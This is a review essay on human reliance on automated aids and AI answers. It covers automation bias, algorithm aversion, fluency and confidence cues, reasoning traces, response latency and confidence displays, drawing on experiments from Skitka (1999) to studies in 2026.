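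Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students steered with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, the aid monitored the system, announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

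Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told students in advance that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right. An *omission error* is missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

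| Events | Handled correctly without the aid | Handled correctly with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total.)

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without automation outperformed those with it. They did so by a wide margin on the 12 events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better. The aid was therefore worth having if every mistake is equally serious. If a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the others, the aid did more harm than good. An AI tool that handles routine cases well but fails on unusual, important ones could easily do more harm than good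 too.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. Yet they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. In a survey, they would have appeared to trust the aid too little, even though they relied on it too much. This is a good reason to be sceptical when users say they are cautious about AI answers.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

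The order to check, the word "Verify" and the second crew member made no detectable difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 in the group that learned only that they could check. But they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. So a warning can help a little if it describes the exact mistake to avoid. The participants were students earning course credit, with no real aircraft at risk, and people with more at stake may behave differently.

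### Why experts are affected too

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as results of how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to those that seem to be going well, as tasks handled by a reliable aid nearly always do. They then check the underlying information too rarely, or check it but give it too little weight. This would explain why Skitka's students followed a wrong instruction even with a gauge on the same screen.

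The review found that both problems affected experts as well as novices and that practice and training did not easily remove them. In one comparison, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In another study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

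Experts can check an answer faster and are more likely to find an error, but they may not check at all. Someone who has used an aid for years has also seen it succeed far more often than a beginner has. If people skip checks because their attention is divided, we would expect an experienced mathematician with 12 emails to answer to skim an AI proof much as a student would. The mathematician would be better at finding an error only after reading the proof properly.

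Alberdi (2009) objects that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe what people are doing and lead to ineffective remedies, because training and new procedures don't address all the causes. People can miss errors without over-relying on automation. In the earlier checking example, the user with display B missed three errors by leaving the 95% answers unchecked, but checking them would not have been worthwhile. Commission errors in Skitka's experiment are better evidence of a real bias, because students had an accurate gauge or map in front of them and had been warned that the aid could be wrong.

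### What happens after people see a failure

People can also trust automation too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

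Explaining an aid's mistakes may not produce the right amount of trust. Telling users that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person could help if they learn to be careful with shadows. But if the explanation only makes the mistakes seem understandable, users may keep trusting an aid they should stop using.

Mistakes on easy tasks can damage trust more than mistakes on difficult ones. In two other experiments on finding targets, people whose aid made mistakes on easy targets also trusted it less on difficult ones. They disagreed with it on difficult targets more than people whose aid had failed only on those, and they performed worse overall. Doubting a human colleague's work on hard tasks after seeing them fail at easy ones is often sound, since someone who gets easy things wrong will probably get hard things wrong too. The same inference is less safe with a language model. A model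 that can't count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" may still write a correct proof, and a user who has seen it miscount may reject the proof.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people had worked with an automated aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. Failures changed trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct recommendations did. A single failure might therefore make a complacent user more careful or lead them to abandon a useful tool.

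Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the second reaction *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Such reluctance can be wasteful. If a check costs 20 and a missed error costs 200, as in the earlier example, a user who checks 100 answers from an AI that is right 99% of the time spends 2,000 to avoid an expected loss of 200. In the armed forces, people may die if users trust an AI too much or too little. Samotin (2026) describes concern about both automation bias and algorithm aversion in military decision aids, and says evidence on how militaries actually use AI is still limited.

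People may reject advice without having seen many failures. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision game with help from an intelligent assistant. The researchers varied how many errors it made and whether it explained its suggestions. MeriTalk's *When the Stakes Are High, Will People Trust AI?* reports that two-thirds of the players' decisions went against the AI, regardless of how many errors it made. Players who said they knew this type of game well used the assistant less and performed significantly worse than players who claimed less familiarity.

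### Giving people better feedback

Lowering trust across the board to reduce complacency will increase disuse, while raising it across the board will increase misuse. Reducing both requires giving people information that helps them distinguish the cases where automation is reliable from those where it isn't. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the problem comes from the design of automation, particularly inadequate feedback, rather than from how much is automated. For example, an autopilot that compensates for a growing fault without alerting the crew hides the fault from them until it can no longer compensate.

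In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested better feedback with 30 instructor pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. A decision aid helped the pilots detect and respond to the ice. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence updated as conditions changed. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

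Overall reliability is like display A in the earlier example, which showed 80% for every answer, and changing confidence is like display B, which separated the risky answers from the safer ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from trained pilots who used an aid for one well-defined problem and soon felt the effect of a wrong response in the simulator.

People can also learn how accurate their own judgments are. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was, and gave them training and feedback so they could assess their own accuracy. Participants could then compare the two, and they came to rely on the algorithm selectively. Most AI users don't have either figure, but they could make the same comparison by keeping a record of their own mistakes and the model's.

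### A system with no fixed function

Each aid in these experiments did one job, and an operator could learn how well it did that job. A general-purpose model might answer an email, summarise a contract and then attempt a proof. Its success rate differs for each task, and an update can change all of these rates.

In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, but they could see malfunctions on their displays. A student who can't recognise a bad proof won't notice when a model becomes less reliable, so the change can't make them more alert.

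Users can build up trust in a model on easy requests and then apply it to hard ones. If a model succeeds on 98% of routine requests, there is about a 74% chance that a user who makes 50 of them will see at most one failure. That record accurately reflects how the model does on routine requests, but it is very little help in judging the model's answer on a lemma where it has a 50% chance of success.

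The old results are hard to apply directly to AI answers because the effort of checking and the time available for it differ. Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at an accurate gauge, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. A user who would need an hour to check an answer is more tempted to skip the check. But the students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while steering an aircraft, whereas an AI user can usually check an answer later.

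Changing how people work is also easier for an organisation than for someone using a chatbot alone. A hospital can require a pharmacist to check certain prescriptions, and an airline can schedule time in a simulator. Both organisations know roughly which cases are dangerous. With a general model, someone first has to find out where it fails, so this approach still depends on records of how well the model performs on different tasks.

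### When a person makes the result worse

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) discusses the assumption that a person with an automated aid will do better than either would alone. That assumption is often wrong, and it can fail because the aid is too poor or too good.

People may keep following a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold for a useful aid at about 75% reliability, citing work that includes a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. Skitka's figures suggest a similar threshold. If her students had kept responding in the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on more than about 20% of events. These thresholds are not universal, since in some studies aids below them still helped people who could also see the raw information.

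According to the same paper, when the aid is better than the person, the pair usually does better than the person alone but worse than if the person had always followed the aid. Skitka's students who used the aid did only slightly better than if they had always followed it. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and they handled 88.7 correctly, although accurate gauges and a map would have let them get all 100 right.

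Suppose an AI is right a fraction $a$ of the time. A human reviewer corrects a fraction $c$ of its wrong answers and mistakenly changes a fraction $f$ of its right answers to wrong ones. The accuracy after review is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c,$$

which is higher than $a$ only when

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong answers and spoils only 5% of the right ones.

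| AI's accuracy | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 93.3% |
| 99% | 94.7% |

This fairly good reviewer improves the answers until the AI reaches about 92% accuracy, and makes them worse above that. At 99% accuracy, the reviewer corrects six errors in every 1,000 answers and introduces about 50 new ones.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known evidence on human–AI combinations, shows a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, people's changes will probably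 make results worse more often, unless reviewers become more selective about when to intervene.

People who want to keep human review have some good replies. Review has purposes besides accuracy, since someone must answer for the decision, and Bainbridge noted that the public may not accept a high-risk system with no human component. An AI that is 99% accurate on average may also be much less accurate on some kinds of case, and the reviewer in the table would be very useful for those.

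That is an argument for reviewing hard cases and leaving easy ones alone, but hard cases are also hard for the reviewer. In Schröppel's experiment, where half the solutions were wrong, people who read ordinary step-by-step text judged 68% correctly. If a reviewer is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, and can fix every wrong answer they recognise, the final accuracy equals the share of answers the reviewer judges correctly. A reviewer who judges 68% correctly would then improve an AI's answers only if the AI was right less than 68% of the time.

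A reviewer can do better with information the AI lacked, such as a patient's history or the result of an independent calculation. An employer can also let reviewers query an answer but bar them from overruling it without new evidence. A mistaken suspicion then wastes some time but doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

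## Do readers mistake fluent reasoning for deep thinking?

A reviewer who can't follow an argument still has to decide what to do with it. The mathematics student may be unable to judge the hardest step in a proof of the thesis lemma, but they can see that the proof reads smoothly, sounds confident and took the model four minutes to produce. Psychologists studied all three cues long before chatbots became common and found that people take each as a sign of truth or quality.

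### Three shortcuts

Processing fluency is how easily someone reads and understands a text. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly from the background. People judged the clearly visible statements to be true more often than chance, while their judgements of the fainter ones were at chance. They apparently took ease of reading as a sign of truth, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

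In everyday life, it is often reasonable to trust a statement because it is easy to read. Familiar statements are easy to read, and a statement someone has seen many times is more likely to be true than one a stranger has just made up. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites research showing that such shortcuts can be useful when ease correlates with whatever people are trying to judge.

People also treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In a 2004 study by Paul Price and Eric Stone, people compared two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. They tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though he was overconfident. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people considered a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one, but after both had made an error, the hesitant witness could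 seem more credible.

The third shortcut is to judge quality by apparent effort. In a 2004 study, Justin Kruger and colleagues told people that a poem or painting had taken either a short or a long time to make. People rated the same work more highly when they believed it had taken longer. The effect was stronger when quality was hard to judge, as it is for the student with the lemma.

### Why the shortcuts fail with chatbots

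In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus explains why a person's style is some evidence of their knowledge. He uses a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between the ability to talk like a specialist and the ability to do the specialist's work. The two tend to go together because most people who learn the language of a field also learn some of its content, though some people can talk like physicists without understanding much physics.

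A language model learns expert style directly from text that experts wrote, so its style can stay just as good when the content is wrong. People who are guessing often say so, which warns the reader, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's timid or confident wording is only a setting that doesn't depend on the claim. Signs of effort are also unreliable, since a model can write three careful-looking pages in under a minute whether or not it has solved the problem.

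Magnus also warns against trusting a chatbot on an unfamiliar topic because it did well on a familiar one. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When he asked about it directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he asked about a related, much-discussed argument first, it answered fairly well and then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. It would be a coincidence if a human source's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did. But with ChatGPT, the good first answer made a bad second answer both more likely and more believable.

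Some of this argument is now less convincing. Magnus claims that a chatbot has a model of language but none of the world, which is hard to reconcile with the research-level proofs that models have since produced. Damani and colleagues also showed that expressed confidence can be informative, by training a model to report it. Neither objection undermines the argument about style, which requires only that wrong answers read about as well as right ones.

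Readers seem to have trouble telling fluent reasoning from deep thinking. *Beyond "Made with AI"* reports an experiment in which 81 people judged texts without any cue to where the content came from. On average, they rated fluent falsehoods 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result shows that they couldn't tell the two apart, but showing that fluency was the reason would also require comparing smooth and clumsy versions of the same falsehoods.

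Models can also add confidence that the evidence doesn't support. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems repeatedly passed on two scientific texts, one hedged and one assertive. Readers saw either the originals or the versions produced after about a hundred steps. They rated the later versions as more credible, by 0.64 points for one text and 0.90 for the other. They also considered the later versions' level of confidence more appropriate, even though hedged language had become more assertive. Readers' stated intentions changed less than these ratings, so a text may sound more authoritative without influencing decisions much more.

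### Does visible reasoning persuade or inform?

If people judge reasoning by how it sounds, showing them the reasoning should make them accept more answers, right or wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. (Palod also led the experiment on mazes and trace length.) They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems or check the answers.

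Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. A user would face the same 50% success rate at the limit of the model's capability. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

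The paper reports how many right answers each group accepted and how many of all the answers it judged correctly. Because half the answers were right, the second figure is the average of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. For the group that saw only answers, the share of wrong answers rejected was therefore

$$2 \times 53.8\% - 60.9\% = 46.7\%.$$

The third column of the table comes from this calculation. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

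| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All answers judged correctly | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

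The trace raised people's acceptance rate for right answers by 15 percentage points, and for wrong answers by only about two. If it had merely been persuasive, both rates should have risen by similar amounts. So it seems to have helped people recognise right answers, but it didn't help them catch wrong ones.

This is more favorable to traces than the paper's summary, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says that they increased false trust. In the results, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. A footnote acknowledges this and attributes it to those participants' limited knowledge of the subject. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have had equally limited knowledge. The results do support the narrower criticism that people who saw a one-sided explanation still accepted more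 than half of the wrong answers.

Readers rejected wrong answers most often, 53% of the time, when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. A good argument against a wrong answer can identify the actual mistake, and readers may sometimes be able to tell it from the invented mistake in an argument against a right answer. But the rejection rate was only about six percentage points higher than when readers saw the answer alone, and each group judged only around 100 wrong answers, so the difference could be due to chance. The method may also work less well on the hardest problems, since a model that can't solve a problem may not find the flaw in its own answer.

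People who saw both sides made correct judgements 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw the trace. They were more sceptical, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

| Right answers out of 100 | Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Reasoning trace | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| 50 | Arguments for and against | 23.5 | 16.2 |
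| 90 | Reasoning trace | 5.5 | 21.6 |
| 90 | Arguments for and against | 4.7 | 29.1 |

When half the answers are wrong, the two-sided display prevents about four errors and leads readers to reject about four right answers, which is worthwhile if an error does more harm than a needless rejection. When 90% are right, it prevents less than one error and leads readers to reject more than seven right answers, so it is the better choice only if an error does at least nine times as much harm as a needless rejection. Arguments against an answer are therefore most useful on tasks near the limit of the AI's ability.

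Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the trace helpful 56.5% of the time and the argument for the answer 83% of the time, although the model that wrote the argument hadn't produced the answer. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Feeling that they understood the reasoning was thus a poor guide to whether the answer was right. However, people gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

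Seeing the AI's reasoning may even hinder people who don't need it. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem had to write it down before they saw the AI's. They judged 80% of these cases correctly when they saw only the AI's answer, and 64% when they also saw its reasoning trace. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly with only the answer and 59% with the trace. These comparisons rest on few judgements, but they suggest writing down your own answer first, when you have one, and being slow to let a well-written trace change it.

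The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because nobody saw a less fluent version of the same trace. It also used an older model, and newer models' mistakes may be harder or easier to spot.

### Missing steps and a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and short description was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, as far as checks by people and AI could establish. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and then how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

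| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing step, the reader has to know what should have been there. Smooth prose gives no sign of the gap. This matters for proofs, where leaving out a case is a common failure. Park and colleagues examined explanations by six AI models and found that missing steps were the most frequent fault, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some of these omissions may have been harmless, since people also leave out what they think is obvious when they explain a moral judgement, but a proof leaves less room for such omissions.

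People who noticed an error in a flawed explanation gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as people who read a sound explanation. So people do take faults in reasoning into account when they notice them, and the difficulty is getting them to notice.

The researchers also varied the tone by changing individual words, using words such as "might" in hedged explanations, "likely" in neutral ones, and "definitely" or "without doubt" in confident ones. People were less likely to report an error when the tone was confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%). Average trust was 2.70 in both groups, although the study of financial advisers might have led one to expect more trust in the confident AI. Users who truthfully say that confident wording doesn't impress them could therefore still read a confident answer less critically.

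If the three kinds of flawed explanation were about equally common, people reported errors in about 58% of them overall. The averages for the three tones are all well below that, so they appear to include the sound explanations, where reporting an error was a false alarm. Part of the effect of a confident tone may therefore be fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for missing steps, so fewer false alarms probably don't explain all of it.

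Asking people directly whether the reasoning contains an error also makes them more alert than they would be at work, where they might well miss more errors. On the other hand, moral questions have no answer key, and people's trust closely followed whether they agreed with the verdict. Someone checking a calculation would have firmer grounds for doubting the answer.

Readers may rely more on how well an answer is written when the material is demanding. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so density may not be the only cause. But if density did contribute, readers will rely most on style when a problem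 is hard for them, and the model is also more likely to be wrong on many of those problems.

### A display of thinking with no reasoning in it

Chatbots often show a short message about what they are "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested messages that contained no reasoning. They asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. One group saw a thinking panel for five seconds, with a message promising expert guidance and evidence-based strategies. Another saw a message promising empathy, and a third saw no panel. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for all three groups.

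People who saw a panel promising expertise rated the chatbot an average of 71.6 on a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for those who saw no panel. One participant wrote that it "took some time to think through my problem", although the panel had shown only a statement of good intentions.

The group without a panel also didn't have the five-second wait, so the wait may have contributed to the difference. It probably doesn't fully explain it, because people who saw the promise of empathy waited just as long and gave an average score of 65.4, not reliably higher than the group with no panel. The promise of expertise had no clear effect on ratings of competence. Only one of the four questions behind the 100-point score asked about trust, while the others asked whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The results suggest that an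 empty display of thinking can make people feel better understood and perhaps somewhat more trusting.

### Waiting for an answer and watching it appear

A delay alone can make a chatbot seem to be thinking. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use a chatbot for writing or advice tasks. The first word of each answer appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The rest appeared at the same speed for everyone, and GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

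People who waited 2 seconds for the AI's answers gave them an average thoughtfulness rating of 5.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20 seconds. The 9-second group also found the answers more useful than the 2-second group did. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others blamed a technical problem, such as a poor connection.

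These differences are about a third of a point, and the delay had no detectable effect on trust in the information. It also didn't change how often people sent new requests or copied the answers. People may consider a slow answer more thoughtful without relying on it more. But the tasks included slogans and advice to a friend, where there was little to get wrong, so the experiment can't show how a delay affects someone deciding whether to accept a proof.

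Emir Efendić and colleagues found in 2020 that a delay can also make people judge an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, explain that people took slowness as a sign of effort, but they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so effort didn't improve their opinion of it. The same person might see a long pause as careful thought before a proof but as a fault before a sum.

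Chen and colleagues studied delivery outside the laboratory, on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026 the site saved money by sometimes reusing an answer the same model had already given to the same question, with a random draw deciding when. The site's developers meant stored answers to appear gradually, like new ones, but a software flaw made most of them appear almost at once. Half took 0.3 seconds or less, whereas new answers to the same questions typically took 4.3 seconds.

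This let the researchers compare votes on identical text. They found 265 texts that had received votes for or against them in both forms. On average, a text won 57% of these votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. In the random draw, instant delivery similarly lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

Voters gave reasons that sounded like judgements of the content. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. They may not have known that delivery had affected them. The reasons were optional tags that voters chose along with their vote, so some may have looked for a reason after deciding.

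Many of the questions were very simple, such as what the capital of France is, and the ten most common questions accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for reuse. Both answers to such a question may be right, which leaves voters to choose between them by delivery. They might pay less attention to delivery when one answer is clearly better.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found no sign that the slower of two answers gained votes. When a model's provider was busy, its answers took longer to appear for reasons that had little to do with their content. Across 324,029 conversations in which both answers were new, the estimated effect of doubling the time ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4.

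This need not conflict with the experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which a longer wait made answers seem more thoughtful. Their experiment delayed the first word but kept the writing speed constant, whereas busy providers lengthened the whole process. On compar:IA, neither answer appeared until both models had begun, so visitors waited equally long for the first word of each. That wait couldn't have favoured one answer over the other, even if it made both seem more thoughtful.

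The two studies also involved different waiting times. In the experiment, ratings rose when the wait increased from 2 to 9 seconds, but did not rise further at 20. The typical answer in the study of busy providers took 20 seconds, so most of the extra waiting may have come after the point where more time stops making a difference.

Similarly, in 2011 Ryan Buell and Michael Norton showed that people valued a travel website more if it displayed the airlines it was searching while they waited, even though the results were identical. With the display, longer waits didn't make people value the site more and tended to make them value it less. People seem to give credit for visible signs of work, but not in proportion to the time it takes.

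If a chatbot company added delays, its users would probably also ask fewer follow-up questions. On compar:IA, doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Follow-up questions are one of the few ways a user without specialist knowledge can probe a doubtful answer.

### Effort or ease of reading?

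Two explanations fit the votes against instant answers. Voters may have thought a model put more work into an answer that it wrote in front of them. Or they may have found the text easier to follow as it appeared, and skimmed answers that arrived all at once. An earlier experiment with AI writing tools, which Chen and colleagues cite, somewhat supports the second explanation. Readers gave slightly higher ratings to text that appeared a little faster than average reading speed, and they also found that pace the most comfortable.

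Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether gradually displayed answers have an advantage because readers infer effort from the pace or because the text is easier to read. Everyone would read the same answer over the same total time. Half would see it appear at a readable pace, and the other half would see most of it arrive in a burst at the end. Half of each group would also learn that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If this information reduced the advantage of the gradual version while people still found it just as comfortable to read, they had been judging by effort. If the advantage remained, ease of reading would be the better explanation.

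They also suggest using answers of known accuracy and asking people how likely a specific claim is to be correct before asking for their overall opinion. This would show whether delivery changes what people believe or only which answer they prefer. If half the claims were wrong, the researchers could also measure how well people tell right claims from wrong ones. Text that appears gradually might help people follow an argument well enough to find its mistakes, or it might make right and wrong claims equally believable.

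A similar design could test reasoning traces. Researchers could write a smooth and a clumsy version of each trace, with the same steps and errors, and tell some readers that the wording has no connection with whether the answer is right. If only the readers who weren't told this accepted more wrong answers with the smooth version, a simple explanation might be enough to protect them. If the readers who were told also accepted more, companies would have to change how they present reasoning.

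## Do people use confidence displays as intended?

In the earlier checking example, display B saved the user 600 compared with display A, but only because the user believed the numbers and acted on them. Real users may misread a percentage, though this should be less likely than with prose, where fluent writing can mislead them. They may also ignore the number, or believe it when it is wrong. Some will read it correctly but have no better answer to use instead of the AI's.

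### How much of a model's confidence reaches the user

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so people infer the model's confidence from its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information this loses. They recorded the probabilities that three models, all now old, assigned to their own answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. Then 301 people each read 40 answers without the probabilities and estimated the chance that each was right.

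Some of these people read the models' default explanations, while others read versions that opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

| Source of the estimate | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration error* | | | |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Users, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Users, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
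| *AUROC* | | | |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Users, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Users, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC), although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, users also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions spread across the models' confidence levels. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full set, so someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. The users' poor AUROC is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't depend on their overall level of confidence.

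The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

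Matching the wording to the model's probability closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUROC, depending on the model. In the experiment, any answer could come with any of the three openings, so nobody used a chatbot with matched wording. Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the estimates for which the opening happened to fit the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" fitted a probability of up to 65% and "sure" fitted one above 75%. They picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result, but the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the default explanations.

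Asking a model to hedge can also change what it writes. In one example, GPT-3.5 had the right answer to a physics question, but when asked for a short "not sure" explanation, it ended by naming a different option as correct.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't make people's answers more accurate. They became better at recognising doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them and couldn't look anything up.

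### Confident labels on wrong answers

Confidence displays can do harm when they are wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's suggestion labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. People in a pilot study solved about 26% without help.

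The confidence label was high for right answers and low for wrong ones on eight puzzles, reversed on seven, and medium on the other five. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label matched the answer's correctness and by only 2 where it was reversed.

The difference between these two sets of labels is closer to one of discrimination than calibration, though Fregosi and colleagues call them calibrated and miscalibrated. One set separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and the other had them exactly reversed. A real display will fall in between, so the 20-point gain is not an estimate of what better calibration would do for a product.

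The effect of each label is more informative, and the next table shows it as two odds ratios. One compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The other compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they took the advice. Lower is better in both columns.

| Confidence label | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
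|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High displayed confidence made people more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, though most still kept their answer. Low displayed confidence led people to reject right advice on puzzles they had got wrong by themselves. When users are likely to be wrong without help, showing low confidence in a right answer can do as much harm as showing high confidence in a wrong one. This harm is easy to overlook because a cautious display seems safe.

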